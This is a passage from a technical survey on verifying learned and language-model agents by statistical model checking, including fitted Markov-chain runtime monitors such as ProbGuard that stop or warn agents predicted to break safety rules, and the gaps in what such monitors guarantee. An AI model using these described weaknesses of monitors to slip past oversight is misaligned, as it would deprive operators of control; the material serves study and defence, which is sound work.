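Jamroga and colleagues prove that checking such statements is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. If the agents' strategies are deterministic, an algorithm can check them in exponential time. If the strategies may be random, the paper's best bound is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. In their experiments, the voting example with six candidates took about ten minutes with three voters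 and exceeded the 32-gigabyte memory limit with four.

Those experiments covered only deterministic strategies. In *Towards Probabilistic Strategic Timed CTL* (2026), Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues ran the first practical check with random ones, using a related logic whose exact complexity is still unknown. In their example, a controller has to let two particular trains through a tunnel before a deadline, with probability at least 0.8. A deterministic controller without memory fails because it selects the same train every time it returns to the same state. A controller that chooses at random can succeed, but a range computed only for deterministic schedulers without memory would not include its result. With a deadline of 100 time units, the check took about eight minutes for four trains and ran out of memory for five.

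Agents based on language models usually remember earlier events but see only part of the system. According to earlier work cited in the 2025 paper, the problem is undecidable for agents with perfect memory and partial information, even without clocks and with only one agent in the group. This means no algorithm can answer every such question. In a finite model, an engineer can still compute the range for schedulers with full information. That range covers these agents too, but it may be much wider than the range they can reach.

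## Can a trained policy be run inside the model?

If an engineer has a copy of an agent's trained network, the simulator can call the network whenever the model reaches an open choice and carry out the action it returns. The engineer then doesn't need to consider every policy the agent could have. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) describes this method and applies it to a driving game.

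Suppose the coordinator in the lease example is a small neural network that decides, when A's lease expires, whether to renew it or give the file to B. In each run, the simulator pauses at 30 seconds, passes the current state to the network, receives "renew" or "reassign", and continues. Across all possible coordinators, the probability of a late write ranges from 0 to 1/6. Repeated runs with this network estimate the probability under its decisions.

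### Calling the network in every run

A Markov decision process has a distribution T(s, a) over the next state for every state s and every action a that is possible there. The trained network is a function π that returns an action for each state. Combining them gives the probability of moving from s to s′:

P(s → s′) = T(s, π(s))(s′)

Running the trained policy inside the model leaves no open choices, so the result is a Markov chain, and the engineer can sample runs and calculate confidence intervals as for any other chain. The simulator runs the network without examining its weights. Most methods that do analyze the weights verify a single decision, but a crash or a late write usually results from a sequence of decisions.

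A network can also return an action that is impossible in the current state. Gros and colleagues send such runs to an extra "stalled" state, because replacing the action with the network's next choice would hide a fault.

The model must also supply whatever the network takes as input. This is easy if the network reads a few numbers already in the state. For a network that reads camera images, someone would have to translate each state into an image, which Gros and colleagues leave to future work.

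### Racetrack

The test case is Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that serves as a very simplified driving task. A car crosses a grid from a start line to a goal line. At each step, the network chooses one of nine accelerations, which change the horizontal and vertical speeds by −1, 0 or 1 each. With probability 0.2, the road is slippery and the velocity stays the same. For example, a car with velocity (2, 0) that chooses (−1, 1) moves one square across and one up in 80% of cases, and two squares straight ahead in the rest. The car crashes if its path crosses a wall.

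The network had 15 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and nine outputs. It learned by trial and error, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for crashing. Gros and colleagues chose these values because training worked well with them, so the average reward is a poor measure of how often the car crashes. They therefore directly estimated the probability that the car eventually crashes and the probability that it reaches the goal without crashing. The second is a better test because a car can also avoid crashing by never moving.

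They estimated these probabilities for a car starting at rest on each square of three maps, with a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, and coloured the squares by the result. On the smallest map, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the other two it was above 0.5 over sizeable areas, even though these were the networks with the highest rewards.

Gros and colleagues then raised the probability of a slippery road to 50% without retraining the network. To find out how much of the failure was unavoidable, they used an exhaustive tool to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve. Even the best policy sometimes failed, but the network matched it only near the goal line. Farther away, much of the failure was due to the network. An engineer can make this comparison only if the model is small enough for an exhaustive search.

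The confidence level applies to each square separately. One of the larger maps has 990 squares, including walls, so in the worst case about 50 estimates could be off by more than the margin. The number of runs also varied from square to square, which suggests that the tool, modes, used the stopping method that Budde and colleagues classify as unproven. These problems cast little doubt on a crash probability above 0.5, but they would matter for a claim that crashes are rare.

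Each call to the network took between 1 and 4 milliseconds. Gros and colleagues also enlarged one map by dividing every square into up to 25 smaller ones, which gave a model with almost 150 million states. The number of runs per square barely increased, and the time per square grew only in proportion to the size of the map. The number of runs depended more on how well the network drove. Networks that almost always crashed or almost always succeeded needed few runs, and those in between needed the most. Covering every square still took a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing time, or about 18 years.

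Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that the method needs a formal, executable model of the task. A successor, *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), works with Gymnasium, a common programming interface for training environments. It is meant to let people who train agents evaluate them with sound statistics.

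### Controllers for physical machines

In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) sampled runs of neural networks that control physical systems. One network drives an underpowered car up a hill, another makes a two-legged robot walk, and a third holds a magnet in the air. For the car and the robot, the randomness comes from the starting position and speed. The robot's controller has layers of 400 neurons, which made it too large for the exhaustive verification tools of the time. Deciding whether a probability was above or below a threshold took between 7 and 160 simulated walks on average.

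For the car, the results imply that the probability of reaching the top is below 0.3 within 4 seconds, between 0.3 and 0.6 within 7, and between 0.6 and 0.9 within 10. (The paper's text puts the last one above 0.9, which doesn't fit its table of results.)

The procedure recalculates the Clopper-Pearson error after each batch of runs and stops once the error is small enough, which can make wrong results more common than the stated level. For instance, if the true probability is just under 0.9 and the procedure checks after every run at the 5% level, it will wrongly return "above 0.9" within the first 46 runs about 7% of the time. The problem is small when the probability is far from the threshold, and for the car and the robot at least 98 of 100 repetitions of each test agreed.

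### Mission plans for four vehicles

Racetrack and these controllers each involve a single learned agent. Gu, Enoiu and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Mission Planning and Analysis for Multi-agent Systems*, trained a group, using stochastic timed automata. Four autonomous vehicles work in a quarry, where a wheel loader fills trucks with stone. The trucks take the stone to one of two primary crushers and then to a secondary crusher. Only one truck may be at each of these places at a time, and many of the tasks take a random time between a minimum and a maximum, like A's editing. The method has five steps:

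1. UPPAAL SMC simulates the automata many times, with random choices.
2. Each run receives a score. If all tasks are finished, the score is the square of the time left over, and otherwise it is a fixed penalty.
3. A learning algorithm, Q-learning, turns the scores into a table with a value for each action in each state.
4. An additional automaton for each vehicle looks up the available actions and takes the one with the highest value. If two vehicles want the same place, the one with the higher value goes first.
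5. UPPAAL SMC simulates the completed model and estimates how often the vehicles follow the rules.

Gu and colleagues estimated that the vehicles do their tasks in the right place and order, never share an exclusive place, and meet their time limits, each with a probability above 99.8%. With the margin of 0.001 that they used, this is the expected result if no run broke a rule. Trucks were most likely to have to wait at the secondary crusher, usually for less than two time units. In a version with only one truck, the truck normally used the closer primary crusher. When Gu and colleagues added many slow pedestrians on that route and retrained the truck, it usually chose the other crusher.

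The result on time limits is weaker than it looks. The query checks that the clock is still below the limit whenever a vehicle has finished all its tasks, so a run in which the vehicle never finishes also satisfies it. A query that checks whether the vehicle finishes before the limit would have avoided this problem.

The learned policy is also a table, so an engineer could read it line by line, which is impossible with a neural network. But the fifth step does not require a table. The extra automaton could call a network instead, and UPPAAL SMC would sample the runs in the same way.

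### What retraining and new partners change

If the statistical method is sound, running a policy inside the model gives a valid interval for that policy's failure probability in that model. The formula for the number of runs doesn't include the network's size, so the guarantee is the same for 64 neurons as for a trillion parameters, as long as all the runs can be completed. The guarantee applies only while the policy stays frozen. For a language model, this means the prompt, the tools and the settings for random word choice must stay fixed, as well as the weights.

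Gros and colleagues show that an old estimate can be misleading after more training. When they trained a Racetrack network for 90,000 episodes instead of 70,000, its average reward and overall probability of reaching the goal rose slightly. But in one area near the start, the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25. Neither the earlier map nor the rising reward would have revealed this drop.

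If the old and new networks are both deterministic, an engineer can bound how much retraining has changed the failure probability without simulating new runs. The engineer saves the states from the old runs and computes the new network's action in each one. Given the same random draws, the two networks produce identical runs until the first state where their actions differ. If their actions differ somewhere in 2% of runs, the failure probability has changed by at most two percentage points. The 2% is estimated from samples, so it needs its own confidence interval.

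Changing another agent can invalidate the estimate too. With a coordinator that always reassigns, replacing the uniform worker A with the three-stage one lowers the probability of a late write from 1/6 to 1/48. A range over all schedulers avoids both problems if it leaves open the choices of every agent that might change.

Policies that choose at random are no harder to sample, because the simulator can draw an action each time. Replacing such a policy with its most likely action, as some exact methods do, can change the answer. If a coordinator renews with probability 0.6 and reassigns with probability 0.4, a late write has probability 0.4/6, or 1 in 15. Its most likely action is to renew, and a coordinator that always renews never causes a late write. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) avoids this error by building the model from every action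 with a probability above zero.

### Several learned agents

Several learned agents that take turns can be treated as one agent. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends the state with a variable that records whose turn it is, and a small program passes the state to that agent's network. Its tool follows only the states that these networks can reach, then computes the probability exactly. (Dennis Gross is not the Timo Gros who worked on Racetrack.)

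In one game, three agents collect coins on a grid of 16 squares and must not collide. Their networks could reach only 199 states, and the tool took 47 seconds to compute a collision probability of 0.36. In a model of a Pokémon battle, a standard exhaustive check ran out of memory at 31.5 million states, while the two trained players could reach only 6,720. A longer battle didn't finish within 24 hours even with the new method. The largest group had 100 agents, but their task was so simple that only 100 states were reachable.

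The value of 0.36 applies only to this combination of three networks. If the group included a different agent, the reachable states and their probabilities could change, and the tool would have to repeat the whole analysis. A developer with ten versions of each of the three agents would have 1,000 combinations to check.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies multi-agent systems and policies that remember earlier events as the two areas that most clearly expose the limits of current methods. Language-model agents that work in groups belong to both areas.

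Some researchers look for failures without estimating how common they are. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents one such method, DisQ. Agents trained on a shared reward should expect about the same total reward from the same situation, so if one agent's network predicts 100 and another's predicts 20, at least one of them is wrong about what the group will do. DisQ compares these predictions at the start of a possible test and runs the test only if they differ by more than a set threshold. In most of the configurations tried, across four environments, it exposed more failures than ordinary random or search-based testing.

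DisQ picks starting points where failure is likely, so the share of failed tests does not estimate the failure rate. It checks for disagreement only at the start, so it misses disagreements that develop later. It also requires agents whose networks output the predictions it uses, and language models normally don't output these.

### A language model as the policy

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) replaces the network with a language model. A program describes the current state in a prompt and extracts an action from the reply. It queries the language model once for each reachable state, with fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. Another tool then computes the failure probability exactly instead of estimating it by sampling.

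The tasks were small, and the models had at most about eight billion parameters. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a grid of 16 icy squares without falling into a hole, and it often slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell in with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the task. The fifth never fell in, but it could reach only four states, so it could not get to the goal. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger.

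One weakness of the method, however strong the model, is that the program that reads the replies becomes part of the policy. When the program can't find a valid action in a reply, it can substitute a default, so the result may partly reflect a hand-written rule. In another task, where a taxi must not run out of fuel, one model never failed, but two of its answers across six states were invalid.

The other is time. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took 15,276 seconds to cover the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. On a simple stock-trading task, it hadn't finished after five hours.

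### One language model among 320 agents

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues used sampling. Their simulation builds on Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents from two groups live on a grid and move to a random empty square if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The simulation's grid had 400 squares and about 320 agents, and an agent was "happy" if at least 70% of its neighbours were similar.

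All agents but one followed this rule exactly. The remaining agent received a message from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and a language model had to count how many neighbours were similar and how many were different. The model played a member of the blue or red team, so it had to connect the sky with blue and fire with red. The ordinary rule then determined from these counts whether the agent was happy.

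Blando and colleagues first tested four sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on short examples. The two smallest made mistakes or got stuck, while the versions with four and nine billion parameters answered everything correctly. The hardest example had three neighbours, although an agent in the simulation can have eight. They ran this example six times on each model. Even if the answers were independent, six correct ones would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

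Blando and colleagues then estimated the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, in 20 runs with the language model and 20 without. The runs without it took about 2 seconds in total. The runs with it took 8,917 seconds, with 61 calls to the model per run at about 7.3 seconds per call. The curves looked the same, and t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, found no significant difference. They conclude that the language model doesn't change the dynamics.

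The experiment provides little evidence for that conclusion, because it was unlikely to detect a failure. One agent out of 320 changes the share of happy agents by about 0.003, while the intervals could be up to 0.1 wide, which corresponds to 32 agents. An agent that is wrongly unhappy keeps moving and may upset its new neighbours, but even if it upset eight of them, the share would change by less than 0.03.

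Almost all agents are happy towards the end of the runs, so a t-test at that point might detect an agent that never settles. It could not detect an agent that counts every neighbour as similar and is therefore always happy. The program could easily calculate the correct counts, and comparing the language model's 1,220 answers with them would have tested the agent directly.

The cost was also largely avoidable. An agent with up to eight neighbours, each sending one of two messages, can receive 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 different lists. With two possible teams, that makes 1,022 prompts, fewer than the number of calls in the experiment. Because Blando and colleagues turned off random word choice, they could have asked each question once, as Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb did, and stored the answers in a table. This would have taken about two hours, and after that each run would have been as fast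 as in the ordinary model. (Answers can vary slightly even with random word choice turned off, so it would be wise to repeat some of the questions.)

This shortcut doesn't work for a coding agent, because its prompt contains files, messages and its own earlier steps, and the same combination almost never occurs twice. The simulator therefore has to call the language model anew in every run. At the speed of the Schelling experiment, the 18,445 runs that Okamoto's formula requires for a margin of 0.01 would take about 95 days if run one after another. A hundred machines could finish them in a day, and a single machine could finish a threshold test that needs only 350 runs in less than two days. Coding agents could take much longer, because a group of them may produce thousands of long answers per run, compared with 61 short ones in the Schelling model.

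### What nobody has tried yet

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that uses stochastic timed automata to check how language-model agents coordinate. The closest studies each lack part of the combination:

| Study | Learned part | Learned agents | Clocks with random delays | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gros and colleagues | neural network | 1 | no | sampling |
| Gu and colleagues | look-up table | 4 | yes | sampling |
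| Gross | neural networks | up to 100 | no | exact |
| Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb | language model | 1 | no | exact |
| Blando and colleagues | language model | 1 | no | sampling |

Related fields have similar gaps. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that formal verification of multi-agent systems is well established but that, as far as its authors know, nobody has used it to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Dantas and colleagues describe some verification systems that build a model from an agent's recorded plans, and others that define the model in advance and leave the language model's choices open. The second approach again produces ranges over all schedulers.

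More work does the opposite, using language models to help people use the tools, as in the examples of Dolog and colleagues. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) explores how language models can turn written requirements into UPPAAL SMC queries.

Two likely reasons for the gap are cost and the difficulty of producing realistic prompts. To run worker A inside the lease model, the simulator would need actual files for A to edit and a worker B that changes them plausibly. With those additions, the model would be close to a test environment for the real system.

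Timing is a further difficulty, which Racetrack avoids because its car moves in steps. Whether A writes too late depends on how long A takes, and the weights alone don't determine that. With a 30-second lease, a 1,000-token reply arrives in time if the server produces 50 tokens per second, since it takes 20 seconds, but too late if the server is busier and produces only 25, since it then takes 40. Even with the real language model inside the simulation, the engineer would need a separate distribution for the server's speed, based on measurements of the system in use.

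## Can a model be fitted to agents' logs, and how wrong can it be?

Simulations that call a language model at every decision are slow and expensive. It is cheaper to log the agents' behavior, fit a simple probabilistic model to the logs, and analyze that model instead.

To fit a model of worker A, an engineer could log 1,000 of its edits and sort the moments in each log into a few states, such as reading the file, writing, and checking the lease. If A checked its lease before saving in 700 of the edits, the modeled A does so with probability 0.7. The delays come from the logged times, and the coordinator's written rules go into the model unchanged. The simulator can then run without the language model, as fast as it would for a handwritten protocol.

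The fitted model can be wrong because the log is too short, because the model uses one state for situations in which A behaves differently, or because it assumes the wrong distribution for the delays. A longer log fixes only the first problem.

### How ProbGuard builds its model

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model to a language-model agent and uses it to predict rule violations. It monitors a single agent and doesn't analyze coordination, but an engineer could fit a model to each member of a group in the same way.

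One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for ten minutes or more while the stove is on. The method works as follows:

1. Take the yes-or-no statements, called predicates, that appear in the rule. Here they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "ten minutes have passed".
2. Describe each moment of a run by its answers to these questions. Each combination of answers is a state, so three predicates give at most eight states. The engineer removes impossible states and impossible steps between them.
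3. Record runs of the agent and count how often each state follows each other state. In the example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of 16.85%.
4. Adjust the counts for steps that are possible but rare or missing in the log. The result is a Markov chain.
5. While the agent works, identify its current state and use the chain to compute the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold θ, stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

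The adjustment in step 4 is called Laplace smoothing. Let n<sub>ij</sub> be the number of recorded steps from state i to state j, n<sub>i</sub> the number of all steps from state i, and k<sub>i</sub> the number of states that can follow it. The estimated probability of going from i to j is

(n<sub>ij</sub> + α) / (n<sub>i</sub> + k<sub>i</sub>α)

Wang and colleagues smooth their estimates with α = 1, which amounts to adding one imaginary observation of every possible step. Without smoothing, any step missing from the log would have probability zero in the model. In a long log, the extra observations barely change the estimates. But if the agent left a state only ten times, and three states can follow it, smoothing alone gives a step that never occurred a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%.

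### How many recorded runs are enough?

Wang and colleagues want the chain's failure probability to be within ε of the true one, except with probability δ. Using earlier work by Bazille and colleagues on learning Markov chains, they require the log to contain at least this many steps from each state i:

n<sub>i</sub> ≥ (1.1 · B)<sup>2</sup> · (2/ε<sup>2</sup>) · ln(2|S|/δ) · [¼ − (max<sub>j</sub> |½ − n<sub>ij</sub>/n<sub>i</sub>| − ⅔ε)<sup>2</sup>]

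Here |S| is the number of states. Most of the formula resembles Okamoto's, with the error probability δ divided among the states. The new factor, B, measures how strongly a small error in one step can affect the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state. With B = 1, eight states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a state that leads to two others equally often needs 343 recorded visits. Rarely visited states need enough visits too, so the total log may have to be much longer.

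B is large when an agent stays in one state for a long time. In ProbGuard's driving tests, the car remains in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps. If a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of crashing and the same chance of arriving safely, it will eventually crash with probability ½. If the chance of crashing is really 2 in 100,000, that probability is ⅔, so an error of 0.00001 in the chance per step changes it by about 17 percentage points. Wang and colleagues measured B between 10 million and 100 million for driving, which makes the formula useless there.

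For the household agent, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the number of recorded runs reported to be enough ranged from 530 to 100,000. The figure of 100,000 looks too low, because with B = 481 the formula requires at least 15 million visits to every state. Each run would have to visit every state about 150 times on average.

For driving, the chain is fitted without smoothing and has a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored. This takes 185 to 1,016 runs. By Okamoto's formula, counting failures also takes 185 runs to estimate a failure probability to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. The chain's advantage is that it can also make predictions from the middle of a run.

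The experiments used only 30 runs per task or traffic scenario. Counting failures in 30 runs would give a margin of about 0.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires far more runs, and say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data.

Even with a long enough log, the proof of the guarantee still assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states, meaning that its next state depends only on its current one. Wang and colleagues point out that a poor choice of predicates can violate this assumption, and that their bound doesn't cover the resulting error.

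### What the monitor achieved

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home. ProbGuard either stopped the agent when it predicted danger or warned it and let it continue:

| Response to predicted danger | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
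| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while the agent kept 80.4% of its original completion rate. This is a much better trade-off than stopping the agent at the same threshold, which prevented most accidents largely because the agent no longer did most of its work. However, about 38% of the runs with warnings ended with neither an unsafe action nor a completed task.

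Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.37% reduction to support their view that runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing safety rules on agents. They add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. The reduction is an experimental result, and the fitted chain doesn't guarantee it, because the chain describes an agent that receives no warnings. Once ProbGuard has changed the prompt, the agent may behave differently from the one in the log.

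The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios. Its longest warning before a violation was 15.84 seconds, but it gave less than one second's warning in three of the seven dangerous scenarios. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard raised an alarm in every safe scenario. A monitor that always raises an alarm would also give early warnings, so the results at 0.3 are better evidence of how well the model predicts.

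### Models that learn while the agent runs

ProbGuard finishes its model before the agent starts work. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) instead describes a monitor that updates its model as it observes the agent. A developer first lists the agent's states and actions. AgentGuard then counts the transitions between them and regularly passes the resulting Markov decision process to a model checker.

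Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes bugs using 14 tools. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, it might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls the other 25%. A developer could use a model with these probabilities to estimate the chance of a successful repair or notice that the agent is stuck in a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani does not measure how accurate its predictions are, and leaves support for groups of agents to future work.

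Defining the states by hand takes effort, and the definitions can become outdated when the agent changes. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds them automatically. It looks for the yes-or-no question about the recorded data, such as "has the agent written any files yet?", that best predicts which tool the agent will use next. It then splits the recorded moments by the answer and repeats this within each group.

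Koohestani and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 randomly generated sequences of file operations and another 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. It detected unusual lengths and unusual proportions of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about the proportions. They take this as a sign that some states were too general. They had designed a step to split such states but had not yet built it.

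TriCEGAR does not smooth its counts. This helps it recognize unusual behaviour, but a late write would have probability zero in the model if the log contained no late writes.

The probabilities it reports also need careful interpretation. The model leaves the choice of tool open, and the program computes the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure. Both values assume that the agent always chooses the best tool, so they can understate the risk, although Koohestani and colleagues suggest using such values as conservative indicators of it. A cautious user would compute the highest possible probability of failure instead.

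### When the model forgets a message

Suppose B changes the shared file in half of all runs, and sends A a message whenever it does. Later, A reaches the state "ready to save", where it can either reread the file, which lets it include B's changes, or save immediately, which erases them.

A careful version of A rereads the file whenever it has received a message, and otherwise saves immediately. It never erases B's work. A careless version does the opposite, perhaps because it takes the message to mean that B has dealt with everything. It erases B's work whenever B changes the file, which happens in half of all runs.

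If the engineer leaves the message out of A's states, both versions produce the same fitted model. Each version rereads the file in half of its visits to "ready to save", so A rereads with probability 0.5 in the model, whether or not B has changed the file. The model therefore predicts a lost update with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The true value is 0% for the careful version and 50% for the careless one. A million logged runs would give the probability of rereading to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the model would still predict 25%.

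In this example, the engineer could discover the mistake by counting the lost updates in the log, but that doesn't work for a failure too rare to appear there. The engineer could also split the log by an earlier event and check whether A's next move differs. Splitting by B's message would show rereading rates of 100% and 0%, but the engineer would have to think to test that event.

An engineer who knows that the message matters can solve the problem by adding it to the state. But each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so twenty could produce over a million, each of which might need hundreds of recorded visits. Automatic grouping does not remove this difficulty. TriCEGAR, for example, could not yet group states by the content of text, such as the messages between language-model agents.

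Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, found the same kind of error in measurements of a real database. Instead of relying on existing logs, they used active automata learning, in which a program sends a system different sequences of inputs and infers its states from the outputs. The program then plans a route that follows every transition at least 1,000 times, to measure how long each one takes.

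In a test by Dengler and colleagues, the learner combined four database tables in different orders and measured the delay at the end. When the learned states kept no additional history, the final step appeared to take 191 milliseconds on average, whatever the order. When the states recorded the last table added, the averages ranged from 47 to 432 milliseconds, and when they recorded the last two, the range was 21 to 442. Recording a third made no difference. Dengler and colleagues note that the 191 milliseconds isn't a meaningful average, because it depends on how often the learner tried each order.

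Remembering more steps makes learning slower. The database automaton grew from 18 states to 49 when the learner tracked two previous steps, and in general the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps remembered. The method also requires a system that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, with randomness only in the delays, a condition that language models usually don't meet.

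Other researchers have learned stochastic timed automata from recorded runs alone by merging states that appear to behave alike. According to Dengler and colleagues, these methods don't ensure that the log covers all states evenly or guarantee that the inferred structure is correct.

At the other extreme, a model can keep the entire history. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents *LLMChecker*, a tool in which each state is the complete text written so far. It follows only the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and combines all the others into a state where the analysis ends.

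Following three tokens at each step leads to 59,049 texts after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty. If the three tokens have a combined probability of 90% at each step, these texts cover only 35% of the total probability after ten steps. This approach can work for a short answer, but not for a coding agent that writes thousands of tokens.

### Slow replies

Errors in the delay distribution are most serious when a protocol depends on rare, long waits. Suppose the coordinator extends the lease to 120 seconds, and the engineer knows only that A's edits take at least 5 seconds and average 20. The table compares three of the many distributions that fit this description. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the delay is normally distributed, here with a standard deviation σ of 1.

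| A's editing time, in seconds | Probability of exceeding 30 | Probability of exceeding 120 | 99th percentile divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform between 5 and 35 | 0.167 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 plus an exponential delay with mean 15 | 0.189 | 0.0005 | 4.8 |
| 5 plus a lognormal delay with mean 15, σ = 1 | 0.156 | 0.0056 | 7.0 |

With a 30-second lease, the engineer's choice of distribution hardly matters, and the lognormal model predicts slightly fewer late writes than the others. With a 120-second lease, it predicts about twelve times as many as the exponential model. If the coordinator grants 1,000 of these longer leases a day, the uniform model predicts no late writes, the exponential model about one every two days, and the lognormal model five or six a day.

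A log of ordinary size can't settle the question. If the lognormal distribution is correct, 100 logged edits still have a 57% chance of containing none longer than 120 seconds. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Dengler and colleagues use, bounds the sampling error for any distribution. If a log contains k independent delays, the probability is at most 2e<sup>−2kε²</sup> that, for some length, the share of logged delays up to that length differs from the true share by more than ε. Okamoto's bound has the same expression. For 1,000 delays and 95% confidence, ε is 0.043, which is far too large to distinguish a probability of 0.0005 from one of 0.0056.

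Measurements of language models suggest that long delays are common. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and compared their lengths. On average, a prompt's 99th-percentile length was 10.77 times its median. An exponential distribution passed a standard test of fit for only 10.7% of the prompts, a lognormal distribution for 60.3%, and a log-t distribution, which makes very long responses more likely still, for 93.1%.

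These figures are for response length, but if a model writes at a steady speed, the time it takes is proportional to length. According to the study, the distribution might have this shape because a response ends when the model produces a special end token, and on some paths, such as in the middle of a structured list, that token stays unlikely for a long time. However, each prompt had only 100 responses, so the test of fit gives little evidence about the slowest 1 in 1,000.

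The wait for a response to begin adds more variation. In one configuration tested in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), the median wait for the first token was 0.52 seconds and the 95th percentile was 12.5 seconds, 24 times as long. With other settings, the 95th percentile was only about twice the median. Waits can still be long when the ratio is small, because in one of these cases the server was overloaded and the median was 63.3 seconds.

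*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) compared three small models on inputs of about 32,000 tokens. Their median latencies were between 90 and 750 milliseconds, but their 99th percentiles were between 6 and 8.7 seconds. The 99th percentile was 8 times the median for Qwen2.5-7B and 95 times for Llama-3.1-8B, so an engineer can't safely reuse the shape of one model's latency distribution for another.

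A model's name doesn't determine its speed. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that latency and throughput varied over time and among providers of the same open-weight model. In one comparison, choosing among providers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% higher average throughput than using its official service. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) explains that a provider may also switch between models without telling its users, which can give the distribution of delays two separate peaks.

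For groups of agents, published figures are often averages. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) measured four multi-agent systems on school mathematics problems and found average times per problem from 11.7 seconds for the paper's own system to 81.2 seconds for the slowest. The total time depends on the longest chain of agents that have to wait for one another, so one slow reply in that chain delays the answer. Such averages help in choosing a rough lease length, but they don't determine how often an agent will exceed it, as the three distributions show.

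### How small errors add up

An engineer may want to know how much errors in individual decisions can affect the failure probability of a whole run. Suppose that at every decision, given everything that has happened so far, the model's distribution over the agent's next moves differs from the real one by at most η in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the distributions give move a the probabilities p(a) and q(a), it equals

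½ Σ<sub>a</sub> |p(a) − q(a)|

It is possible to draw one move from each distribution in such a way that the two moves are identical with probability 1 minus the total variation. Now imagine running the real system and the model side by side, drawing each pair of moves like this. As long as the two runs have been identical, their next moves agree with probability at least 1 − η. After T decisions, the complete runs are therefore identical with probability at least (1 − η)<sup>T</sup>. If they are identical, either both contain a failure or neither does. It follows that

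|P<sub>real</sub>(failure) − P<sub>model</sub>(failure)| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)<sup>T</sup>

The language model in the Schelling simulation made 61 decisions per run. With η = 0.01 and T = 61, the bound is 0.46, so if the fitted model has a failure probability of 5%, the true probability could be as high as 51%. The error can reach this bound. For example, if the real agent breaks a rule in 1% of its decisions and the modelled agent never does, 46% of real runs contain a violation but no simulated run does.

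T counts the decisions of all learned agents together, including random delays. Ten agents with 61 decisions each make 610 decisions, which raises the bound to 0.998 and makes it practically useless. η would have to be about 0.00016 to reduce the bound to 0.01 for a single agent with 61 decisions. Okamoto's formula requires about 68 million observations of the same situation to reach that precision at 95% confidence for a choice between two moves.

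The actual error is often much smaller than the bound, because many wrong predictions don't affect whether a run fails, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the example with the forgotten message, η is 0.5 because the model rereads half the time in a situation where the real agent either always rereads or never does. With only one such decision, the bound is 0.5, but the error in the predicted rate of lost updates is 0.25.

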